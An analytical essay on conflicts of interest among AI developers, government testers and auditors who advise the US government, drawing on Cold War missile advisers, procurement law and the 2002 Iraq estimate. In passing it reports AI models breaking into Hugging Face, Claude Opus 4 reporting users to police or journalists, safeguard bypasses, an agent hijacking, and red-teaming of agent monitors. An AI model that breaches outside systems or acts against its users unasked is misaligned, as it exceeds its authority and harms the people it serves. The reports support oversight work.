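In 1959 the House Committee on Government Operations told the Air Force that STL would have to become a nonprofit to have a future as an adviser. The committee accepted that STL did important work that the Air Force could not do itself. Ramo argued that STL was unlike other companies because it had no factory, but said it still had to earn a "reasonable return" for its owner. The committee thought a nonprofit would replace the drive for profit with a "quieter sense of dedication" to science and government service.

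STL refused to convert. The Air Force then asked Millikan's committee what to do. In January 1960 the committee reported that the Air Force still needed an outside adviser, but one that was "basically non-competitive". The committee applied this condition to experimental systems and new technical approaches as well as to production, which would have ruled out an adviser with plans like Ramo's for spacecraft.

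Some committee members had interests of their own, including Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, who had chaired the panel on Soviet missiles, and people from Bendix Aviation and Bell Telephone Laboratories. The committee recommended that competitive industry take over much of the detailed direction that STL had been providing, which could have meant more work for companies like theirs. The recommendation may well have been sensible, though, because industry had become much more capable since 1954.

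The Aerospace Corporation was founded in June 1960, at the Air Force's request, as a nonprofit to advise on missiles and space systems. Max Golden, the Air Force's general counsel, described this as the last of three steps. The Air Force had first relied on a single manufacturer to direct each project, as Boeing did for the B-52 bomber, then on a company that could not make the hardware, and finally on a nonprofit.

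The Air Force never applied the last step to the missiles that had prompted the complaints. To avoid disrupting urgent work, it left STL in charge of systems engineering for the Atlas, Titan and Minuteman missiles, though many of STL's key staff moved to Aerospace. The Air Force planned to give Aerospace responsibility for future missiles. But for the next 20 years the country mainly improved Minuteman, so in 1984 TRW still had the missile work and Aerospace worked for the Air Force only on space systems.

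Aerospace also needed information from companies with which it had no contract. The Air Force solved this by adding a clause to each company's own contract that required the company to attend meetings with Aerospace and answer its technical questions. Jensen explains in *The Nonprofit Aerospace Corporation as Third Party Systems Architect-Engineer* that Aerospace promised to protect the companies' trade secrets as carefully as its own but reserved the right to pass them to the government. Employees in sensitive positions had to disclose their outside interests periodically. Jensen reports that industry received these policies well, but he was the corporation's general counsel, so this claim calls for some caution. Any independent assessor of AI would have the same problem getting information, because the companies under assessment hold most of the evidence.

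### What the nonprofits cost, and whom they depended on

Congress had encouraged the Air Force to create Aerospace but soon complained about the expense. The House Appropriations Committee objected that taxpayers were indirectly paying the staff of such nonprofits more than civil servants earned. It called many of the contracts "merely a subterfuge to avoid the restrictions of civil service salary scales" and recommended cutting Aerospace's fiscal 1962 budget from $35.2 million to $30.2 million.

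The argument for Aerospace's pay was that it had to roughly match industry's to compete for engineers. That seems right, and an organization that paid less might not have been able to judge the contractors' work. But the cost of such organizations was rising quickly. In fiscal 1960 the Defense Department's contracts with nonprofits came to $370 million. Only 7 per cent, about $26 million, went to non-academic organizations that mainly reviewed and guided other companies' work. Two years later Aerospace's proposed budget alone was more than that $26 million.

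A nonprofit can also want to grow, even without shareholders. In notes attached to the 1960 report, members of Millikan's committee warned that only the Air Force could limit a nonprofit's size, by limiting the work it assigned. They thought a profit-making company's negotiated fee might restrain its growth automatically.

The Air Force responded to its critics by tightening its control over the nonprofits. The second part of Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’* (1961) reprints a policy statement by the secretary of the Air Force, Eugene Zuckert, on Aerospace, RAND, MITRE and two others. The five corporations would have to coordinate with the Air Force before working for anyone else, and open their business affairs to its scrutiny. At least one corporation's charter already let the secretary decide what happened to its assets if it closed, and Zuckert wanted the others to do the same.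 He saw no conflict between this control and "independence on technical matters".

That is easier to believe about some technical matters than others. The Air Force had no reason to want bad advice about which of two engines was better, but it had a strong reason to prefer high estimates of the Soviet threat. An organization that relied on the Air Force for work took a risk if it argued that the threat was small. The magazine, which is published by an association that supports the Air Force, was sympathetic to the nonprofits and offered little evidence on this point.

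These organizations were the forerunners of today's federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), non-commercial bodies that each advise a government sponsor. By 1984 the Pentagon had six. They did not manufacture anything, work for the defence industry or compete with private organizations for defence business. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchases, has long placed similar limits on FFRDCs.

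An adviser can also give up this status. RAND created the System Development Corporation to program a computerized air defence system when no private company could do it. Once commercial programmers could, the Air Force made the corporation compete for Air Force work, and in 1969 the corporation became a profit-making company. An FFRDC with expertise in frontier AI would probably be tempted to do the same, since its staff could earn much more in the industry.

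### Three kinds of organizational conflict

The government can't turn every adviser into a nonprofit, so for most contractors it relies on rules about organizational conflicts of interest. A contractor has such a conflict when its other business could impair its objectivity or give it an unfair advantage. The rules in the Federal Acquisition Regulation cover all kinds of purchases and apply to nonprofits as well as companies. The Department of Defense traces the usual list of three types of conflict to a 1995 decision in a contract dispute, *Aetna Government Health Plans*.

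| Type of conflict | How it arises | Example involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Biased ground rules | A company helps to write the requirements for a purchase and then competes for it | A developer persuades the Pentagon to require a feature that only its own model has |
| Impaired objectivity | A company has to judge something that affects its other business | A developer forecasts the dangers of a model it is selling |
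| Unequal access to information | A company learns something from government work that its competitors don't know | A developer hears about the Pentagon's plans for AI in a briefing and then bids for the work |

Unequal access is the easiest of these to fix. The government can give all the bidders the same information, or the company can keep staff who saw it away from those preparing the bid. Separating staff does little about impaired objectivity, because the advisers still work for a company that could gain or lose from their advice. In that case, the government needs a different adviser, or the company has to give up the business that causes the conflict.

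A threat assessment from an AI developer mainly raises concerns about impaired objectivity, but it can also bias the ground rules of a later contract competition. If a developer convinces officials that China will soon use AI agents to run cyberattacks at enormous scale, the officials will probably write requirements for defences that can match those attacks. The developer may then have an advantage in the competition even if it never commented on the requirements.

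### The 2009 reform and the sale of TASC

In 2009 Congress restored something like the hardware ban in the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation* (2026), an interim replacement for part of its procurement rules, contains the current rules under the act. For the largest weapons programmes, officials must get engineering advice from FFRDCs or other sources independent of the programme's contractor. A company that provides systems engineering and technical assistance to such a programme may not then develop or produce a weapon under it, either as the main contractor or as a major subcontractor. The restriction also covers the adviser's affiliates, which closes the loophole that Thompson Products had left in the 1954 ban.

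The restricted work includes "conducting risk assessments". In context, this means work that supports a purchase, so the risk is probably that a weapon will be late, expensive or ineffective. The phrase resembles the "risk forecasting" in the AI agreements, but a general briefing on Chinese AI would not obviously count as restricted work.

Officials cannot waive the ban, but it has an exception. The head of the contracting office can allow an adviser to build the weapon if the Pentagon needs that company's expertise and the company can still give objective advice under an agreed plan. AI developers could make a strong case that their expertise is needed, but it would be harder to show that their advice would be objective, because they would still profit from the sale even with a plan in place.

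Congress has also restricted "lead system integrators", companies that, like Ramo-Wooldridge, direct a major project while others do most of the building. They generally may not have a direct financial interest in any part of the system. Since October 2010, the Pentagon has been able to give this role on a major system only to companies that already had it in January 2008.

The 2009 reform soon led one contractor to sell its advisory business. Northrop Grumman, which had bought TRW in 2002, made many complex systems and also owned TASC, which helped government agencies plan and oversee such systems. In late 2009 it sold TASC for $1.65 billion to a group led by the investment firms General Atlantic and KKR, citing the government's concerns about conflicts of interest. The Pentagon did not propose its detailed rules until the following April, so the prospect of losing weapons work was apparently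 enough to prompt the sale.

The sale left TASC's advisers with owners who did not build the same weapons, although investment firms can own other companies that benefit from defence spending. A sale also suited TASC because its main asset was its staff's expertise, which a new owner could buy along with the company. An AI developer's threat forecasters, by contrast, are valuable largely because they can see the company's unreleased models. If the developer sold their unit, they would know less within months unless the developer kept giving them access, which would make them dependent on it again.

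### Do the rules reach AI developers?

The Pentagon's agreements with AI developers mostly fall outside these rules because of their legal form. OpenAI and Anthropic have "other transaction" agreements, and Google and xAI probably do too, since theirs came out of the same programme. Legally, these agreements are not procurement contracts, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation generally does not apply to them. Congress has applied one procurement ethics law to them, but that law deals mainly with job offers to officials and leaks of bidding information.

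Officials can still negotiate a conflict-of-interest clause into such an agreement. The redactions make it hard to tell whether they did so in 2025. The office in charge had little reason to insist on a clause that might exclude its suppliers from later work, because its job is to speed up the military's use of AI.

The incentives have reversed since 1954. Ramo-Wooldridge could direct the missile programme only if it gave up making the missile, whereas the AI developers' agreements combine advice with prototypes that can lead directly to production contracts. The Pentagon has kept using this type of agreement with OpenAI. It extended the 2025 award to June 2027, according to HigherGov, a website that tracks federal contracts. US Cyber Command signed a separate $3.5 million agreement in October 2025, which HigherGov lists as "AI platform training".

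An ordinary contract would at least have required an official to look for conflicts, but it might not have kept the developers from both advising and selling. The strict 2009 rules cover only the largest weapons programmes, and each of the four agreements has a ceiling of $200 million, well below the usual threshold. The general rules exempt companies that develop a system, because the government expects them to design around what they already know and does not treat the resulting advantage as unfair. An AI developer could plausibly claim this exemption. It makes sense for engineering, where the developer's knowledge improves the product, but it is a poor fit for advice about how worried the government should be.

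The Trump administration has been rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation since 2025, under an order to keep only provisions that are required by statute or essential to sound procurement. The conflict-of-interest rules remain in place so far. The Pentagon's interim text, in force since 17 February 2026, keeps the restrictions from 2009 and still refers to the regulation's general conflict rules. In September 2026 the council that writes the regulation proposed permanent versions of the parts on research contracts and contractors' conflicts of interest. According to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the proposals give no date for the final rules.

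Attempts to modernize the conflict rules have moved slowly. The council proposed new ones in 2011 and withdrew them ten years later because so much time had passed. In 2022 Congress ordered another attempt after an outcry over a consultancy that had advised drug companies and their federal regulator at the same time, as Haynes Boone's *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse* recounts. The council published a proposal in January 2025 but left it out of that year's rewrite, saying it would deal with the proposal separately, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45*. AI developers have a more direct conflict than the consultancy did, because the government might regulate the developers themselves.

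Advisers on official committees come under different rules. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies to most groups from which federal agencies seek collective advice. It requires balanced membership and, unless the subject is classified or otherwise exempt, open meetings and public records. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that the act applied to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The ruling gave the public more access to the commission's work, but technology executives could still serve on it.

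Committee members may also be subject to the criminal law on personal conflicts of interest if the government appoints them as temporary employees. That law can require someone with a financial stake in a particular decision to stay out of it, although agencies can grant waivers. It does not cover people who openly serve as representatives of an industry. The 1972 act does not apply when a single company advises the government under its own agreement. It also exempts committees that advise the CIA, so it would not have covered the Hyland Panel.

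Developers give much of their advice without a contract or committee seat. None of these rules covered Anthropic's report on Chinese hackers or OpenAI's letters to the White House and Congress. Banning companies with something to sell from lobbying or issuing public warnings would raise serious constitutional problems, because the First Amendment protects both speech and petitions to the government.

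The Pentagon could make developers choose between giving it paid advice and selling it products. Congress in effect gave STL that choice in 1959, and Northrop Grumman faced a similar one 50 years later. Both companies kept the business that made products. AI developers would presumably do the same, because they earn far more from their models than from advice. The Pentagon would then need another way to learn about models before their release.

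## Would government assessors be less biased?

Governments can also test unreleased models themselves. The United States and Britain employ people to do this. These testers have no models to sell, so they lack the developers' most obvious conflict of interest. But they need the developers' permission to test the models, and they work for politicians who may prefer some findings to others.

### What government testers can do

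The American testing body, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, probably because President Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that order. The British body, UK AISI, is part of the government's technology department.

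Neither body can force a developer to hand over a model. CAISI works through voluntary agreements, and in May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often weaken or remove the safeguards on the models they give CAISI, because a model that normally refuses to help with an attack may still be capable of helping.

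Britain spends far more on this work than the United States. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). UK AISI's budget for the same year was about $88 million, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says Britain has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The budget ratio depends on what one counts, since *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* could give only a range for CAISI's fiscal 2025 funding, between $10 million and $20 million.

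Even a small testing body can find problems that a developer has missed. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* describes two flaws in an OpenAI product that the company's engineers had thought useless to an attacker. Researchers working with CAISI combined the flaws with a known hacking technique and took over another user's AI agent about half the time. British and American testers also found a way around Claude's safeguards so serious that Anthropic rebuilt the whole system. These accounts come from the companies, which had reason to advertise their cooperation, but neither would have gained by inventing an embarrassing flaw.

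### The case for more government testing

Egan and colleagues argue that the government is responsible for national security while private companies have most of the AI expertise. Companies don't bear all the harm from an attack that their models make possible, and competition discourages them from spending time and money on safeguards. They also lack the classified knowledge needed to judge some dangers, such as whether a model's advice would really help someone build a nuclear weapon.

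Testing American models can also help the government assess foreign threats. Once a frontier model can do something, cheaper and foreign models can usually do it soon afterwards. Officials who learn early what the best American model can do therefore have some time to prepare for criminals or hostile states gaining the same ability, without having to rely on a developer's forecast.

The report also gives reasons to doubt that voluntary cooperation will last. One developer reportedly received legal advice not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because the results might expose it to lawsuits or regulation. Candour can also make a company look worse than its competitors. Anthropic drew criticism in 2025 for disclosing that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users' misconduct to the police or journalists, but in later tests, several competitors'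 models sometimes did the same.

Egan and her co-authors wanted Congress to give CAISI $59.2 million a year. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year. Roll Call reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed.

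More money would help with recruitment, though probably not enough. The highest salary in NIST's AI evaluation budget for fiscal 2025 was $164,000, while OpenAI was offering evaluators $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares. The people best qualified to test frontier models are often those who could build them, so a government tester may well have come from a developer or hope to join one. Such a tester has a conflict of interest even if their employer has none.

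OpenAI has also asked for more money and support for CAISI. This may be public-spirited, but a developer could also reasonably prefer one federal tester to dozens of state regulators, and Obernolte's wider draft law would both make CAISI permanent and limit state AI laws.

### Secret tests under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Under the order, agencies were to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks, would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such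 a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would help officials select those partners.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme will miss dangers if major developers decline to take part, the definition is too narrow or the review is too short. The order came with no new money. The scheme's tests cover only hacking, so it would exclude a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing a biological virus.

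According to Semafor, the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it covers, and does not plan to publish the details. The order also lets officials share their assessments with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore know more about how the government judges their models than most members of Congress do. Officials could hardly have designed the tests without consulting people who build frontier models. But a developer could use these talks to argue for a threshold just above its next model, and outsiders cannot tell whether either company did.

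Semafor defends the secrecy, arguing that the government isn't hiding much because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. It sees the scheme's real use as giving the government a head start on new hacking abilities, including ones it might want for itself. There is also a good technical reason to keep test questions secret, since developers could train their models on them. But officials could keep the questions secret and still publish the threshold, the number of models they had reviewed and the names of developers who refused to take part.

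In August, five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account of the process and standards, with a classified annex if necessary (Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). In November the administration was still refusing to release information, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The scheme may also be less voluntary than it sounds. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warned that companies could come to feel they had to accept pre-release reviews. The Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. These events have probably made developers more willing to hand over their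 models and more wary of annoying the officials who review them.

### The government's own interests

The US government buys AI as well as assessing it. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. For the NSA, a model that hacks well is both a threat and a useful tool. That could affect whether the agency recommends restricting such models or quietly using them, even if it assesses them accurately.

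According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI is also industry's main contact in the government and must guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A public finding that an American model was dangerous would give those governments a reason to regulate it. CAISI's mandate could therefore bias its assessments of American and Chinese models in the same direction as the developers' interests.

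CAISI's publishing record is consistent with such a bias. In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration put the executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing (Senator Budd's office, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August Khanna (2026), a House Democrat, complained to the commerce secretary that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

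The pause was not complete, because NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August. Since mid-2025, the listed assessments of specific models have been of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, apart from a joint exercise with UK AISI. Some of them compare the Chinese models with American ones. The public therefore sees the weaknesses of Chinese models in detail and very little of CAISI's work on unreleased American models. Each report can be accurate even if the collection is misleading, as with the security firms that wrote mostly about attacks on companies.

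CAISI has a fair excuse, because anyone can download and test an open Chinese model, whereas American developers share unreleased models in confidence. CAISI's findings on Chinese models also look sound where others have checked them. For example, UK AISI reached a similar view of GLM-5.2.

The White House has taken closer control of CAISI. In April 2026 it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of the centre. Transformer reported that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. One can reasonably object to letting someone who recently worked for a developer judge its models and its competitors', but the administration knew where Burns had worked when it hired him. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

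In October the administration was planning to have three senior CAISI officials report to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, critics worry that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and outsiders would notice the extra money much sooner than a suppressed finding.

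### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

American intelligence agencies badly misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes in 2002, although they had no commercial stake in the assessment. That September, as the Bush administration argued for confronting Iraq, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on the country's weapons. The agencies wrote one in about three weeks, stating that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion in 2003, American inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

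Much of the error about Iraq's weapons came from two pieces of evidence. Iraq had been trying to buy thousands of strong aluminium tubes, and the CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The government's best centrifuge experts, at the Energy Department, correctly thought the tubes were probably for something else. The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons rested largely on a story made up by an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA did not interview until 2004.

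Two official inquiries blamed poor analysis. The Senate intelligence committee reported in 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgements overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it, and criticized "group think". It found no evidence that officials had tried to pressure analysts to change their judgements. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb called the agencies "dead wrong". It also found no sign of political pressure on analysts' conclusions, but said they had worked in an environment that "did not encourage skepticism". The president had not authorized the commission to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence.

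Critics thought the inquiries had looked for too crude a form of politicization. Paul Pillar, a senior intelligence officer who had worked on the estimate, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2006 that nobody needed to order analysts to change their conclusions, because they knew which findings the White House would welcome and which would bring another round of hostile questions. The CIA's ombudsman for politicization had told the Senate committee that the administration's "hammering" on Iraq was harder than any he had seen in his 32 years at the agency.

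The political scientist Robert Jervis studied the inquiries into prewar intelligence on Iraq and was less convinced that political pressure explained the errors. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had weapons programmes. American analysts resisted the claim that Iraq was working with al-Qaeda, even though the pressure on them was probably strongest on that question. The CIA had also reached its view of the aluminium tubes in April 2001, well before the administration began making its public case for war.

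Jervis seems to be right that political pressure did not create the basic mistake. Pillar's account better explains why so few people re-examined it as war approached, when a finding that Iraq had no weapons would have been very unwelcome. Pillar had his own agency's reputation to defend, though. Interviews with analysts could not have settled the question either, because people who adjust their judgments to suit their superiors may not notice that they are doing it.

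The classified estimate recorded dissents from the State Department and the Energy Department. The version that the agencies published in October 2002 dropped many of the qualifications and did not say which agencies disagreed. The British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons under the authority of its Joint Intelligence Committee. In 2004, an inquiry under Lord Butler found that ministers had not deliberately distorted the intelligence, but that the dossier made claims as strong as the intelligence could support and left out warnings about how limited it was.

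Government assessments of AI could also hide disagreement among experts. Under Executive Order 14409, one official, the NSA director, uses classified tests to decide which models are dangerous enough for the order to cover. The director must consult other agencies but does not have to record their dissents or tell Congress about them. If the Energy Department's scientists disagreed with the NSA about a model, the public might learn of it only years later from an inquiry.

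### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also pressure the companies that advise it. Until the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model allowed on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous lethal weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for "all lawful purposes".

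When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage. By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other companies' models, according to Vincent.

The Pentagon had made its designations under two different laws, and the courts have disagreed about them. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The ruling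 still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The Pentagon has a reasonable point that a supplier should not be able to decide in the middle of an operation what its software will do. But it could have addressed that concern by buying from someone else. Any developer that updates its models can influence them, so the majority's argument could presumably apply to OpenAI or Google if either had a dispute with the government.

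The quarrel was about how the military could use Claude, not about a threat assessment, and there is no public evidence that any developer has since softened a warning. Anthropic kept publishing alarming reports about its own models throughout the summer and autumn. Still, a company that has seen a competitor lose its classified work may hesitate to tell officials something they don't want to hear. It might play down the risks of a military use that the Pentagon favours, or dwell on China because that is a safe subject. Developers brief the Pentagon in private, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice either change.

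## Which separations are proposed for AI, and what would each fix?

Developers have products to sell and governments have policies to defend, so most proposals for AI bring in a third party or limit what an adviser with a stake in the outcome may do. They range from requiring advisers to declare conflicts of interest to forbidding such conflicts. Nearly all the detailed proposals deal with a developer's claims about its own models. Officials who want to check claims about China or hackers would mostly have to borrow from older practice in defence and intelligence.

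### Disclosure and recusal

Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt. Advisers state their interests, and listeners discount the advice accordingly, as the government does in Crawford and Sobel's model. The House of Representatives already asks witnesses about related federal contracts.

Experiments suggest that disclosure can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to guess the value of the coins in several jars. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a few feet away and received advice from another student who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, while others had a conflict of interest because they earned more if it was high. Some of the guessers advised by students with a conflict knew about it.

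Advisers who earned more for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know this, and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by only about $3 more, which did not make up for the extra $4, and they earned less than guessers who didn't know about it.

The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they feel entitled to once the listener has had fair warning, or because they expect the listener to discount their advice and want to offset that. The second reason resembles the spiral in Crawford and Sobel's model.

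Later results are mixed. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers found a similar pattern with house prices. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) reported a different result in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who could avoid a conflict often did so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. That is a good argument for disclosure in medicine or finance, where an adviser can turn down a commission, but an AI developer can't avoid its conflict this way because its business is selling AI.

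Experiments in which students play for a few dollars are a weak guide to how companies behave when they deal with the same officials for years. The greater limitation for AI is that officials in Washington already know what OpenAI sells. They would learn more from details, such as which clauses of a company's contract cover payment for advice, or whether an expert who seems independent owns shares in a developer.

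Recusal goes further, because a person with a stake has to stay out of the decision. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule barring people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. This works for individuals, and its main drawback is that it excludes some of the people who know most. It doesn't address political and ideological conflicts, which the paper concedes are harder to identify than financial ones. A whole company can't recuse itself from its own business, though it could describe an attack and leave the policy recommendation to someone else.

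### Outside auditors

An auditor checks a developer's claims against evidence that the public can't see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and says that nobody can yet deliver the third or fourth.

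Several of its rules are meant to keep auditors independent:

- Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard terms of engagement would stop a developer from shopping around for a lenient auditor.
- People moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would have to wait for a cooling-off period.

None of these changes who pays. Brundage and his co-authors say only that the field should "urgently" explore other ways of paying auditors.

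Kalkar and colleagues address that question in their November 2026 paper. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. The agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. An AI evaluator that depends on repeat business from a developer has the same reason to be lenient.

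Their solution is a compulsory fund. Developers would pay fees in advance, based on how much evaluation their models needed. One body, not necessarily part of the government, would decide which evaluators were qualified, and a separately governed administrator would choose and pay an evaluator for each job. Evaluators would bid by submitting a test plan and would be paid for completing its stages, whatever they found. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not pick a replacement.

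Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. If the only possible findings were "safe" and "unsafe", a developer could improve its chances of passing by withholding evidence that might support an "unsafe" finding.

The paper offers the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors of American companies, as a model. Companies must pay fees to support the board, but they still hire and pay their own auditors, so the proposal for AI goes well beyond the precedent. A closer match is a British rule that lets the financial regulator appoint an expert to review a firm at the firm's expense.

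The fund would need legislation and several institutions that don't exist yet. A government that controlled the administrator could also choose evaluators who shared its views, a real concern after the White House's interventions at CAISI. The paper's four authors also have an interest in the proposal, since they all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and compulsory evaluation would create work for groups like it. Similarly, *Frontier AI Auditing* has authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four organizations that OpenAI later chose as assessors.

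Legislators have so far left developers more control than either paper proposes. A 2026 Illinois law requires large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028, but each developer will hire its own auditor. California passed a law in September that lets evaluators earn an official designation but doesn't require developers to use designated evaluators. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require an assessment every six months by federally licensed evaluators.

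### A simulation of evaluator capture

There is hardly any direct evidence on how payment affects AI evaluators. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, tried to model part of the problem by simulating six developers that compete over 40 monthly rounds on 13 sets of tests. In the ordinary version, the evaluator doesn't charge. In the "capture" version it becomes a business, and four things change:

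- Developers can pay to submit several versions of a model, and the evaluator publishes the best score.
- Developers that pay also get early information about what new tests reward.
- Four of the six developers receive extra money to spend on submissions.
- The evaluator earns income from the fees and from outside funders.

Paying for more attempts raises a developer's score even if its model is no better. If scores vary randomly around a model's true ability, the best of ten attempts will average about one and a half standard deviations above it.

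The researchers compared the two versions in 30 runs where the developers followed fixed rules, and in two where language models made the developers' decisions. With fixed rules, the market became more concentrated in a few developers' hands, although a difference that large could easily be chance. With language models, the market became less concentrated. In both language-model runs, the gap between a model's published scores and how well it served its users grew by about 0.01, on a scale from roughly 0 to 1. The share of money that developers spent on safety fell by about one percentage point.

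Two runs can't establish an effect, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also removed a delay in reporting scores, which gave the mechanism its best chance of showing up. The larger problem here is that the simulated evaluator makes money by selling extra attempts and never softens a finding to keep a client. The simulation therefore shows how a paid leaderboard might mislead customers, but provides very little evidence about whether a paid auditor would mislead a government.

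### Embedded assessors

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host embedded assessors, outside evaluators whose access to internal systems and data is similar to that of a developer's own staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier trials. In one of them, in March, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about.

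In the summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The investigators could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes.

The two companies' newer arrangements differ considerably. The sources for Anthropic's terms are its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and METR's November report. The sources for OpenAI's terms are its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and accounts by two of its assessors, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

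| Term | Anthropic, with METR | OpenAI, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff, in what Anthropic's chief executive has promised will be an ongoing arrangement | Six Apollo staff for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like", with company equipment and internal tools | Limited to agreed topics; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
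| Redaction | Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November report | OpenAI can have confidential information removed |
| Delay | METR published in November, a week after its investigation ended | OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors write their own reports, but Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

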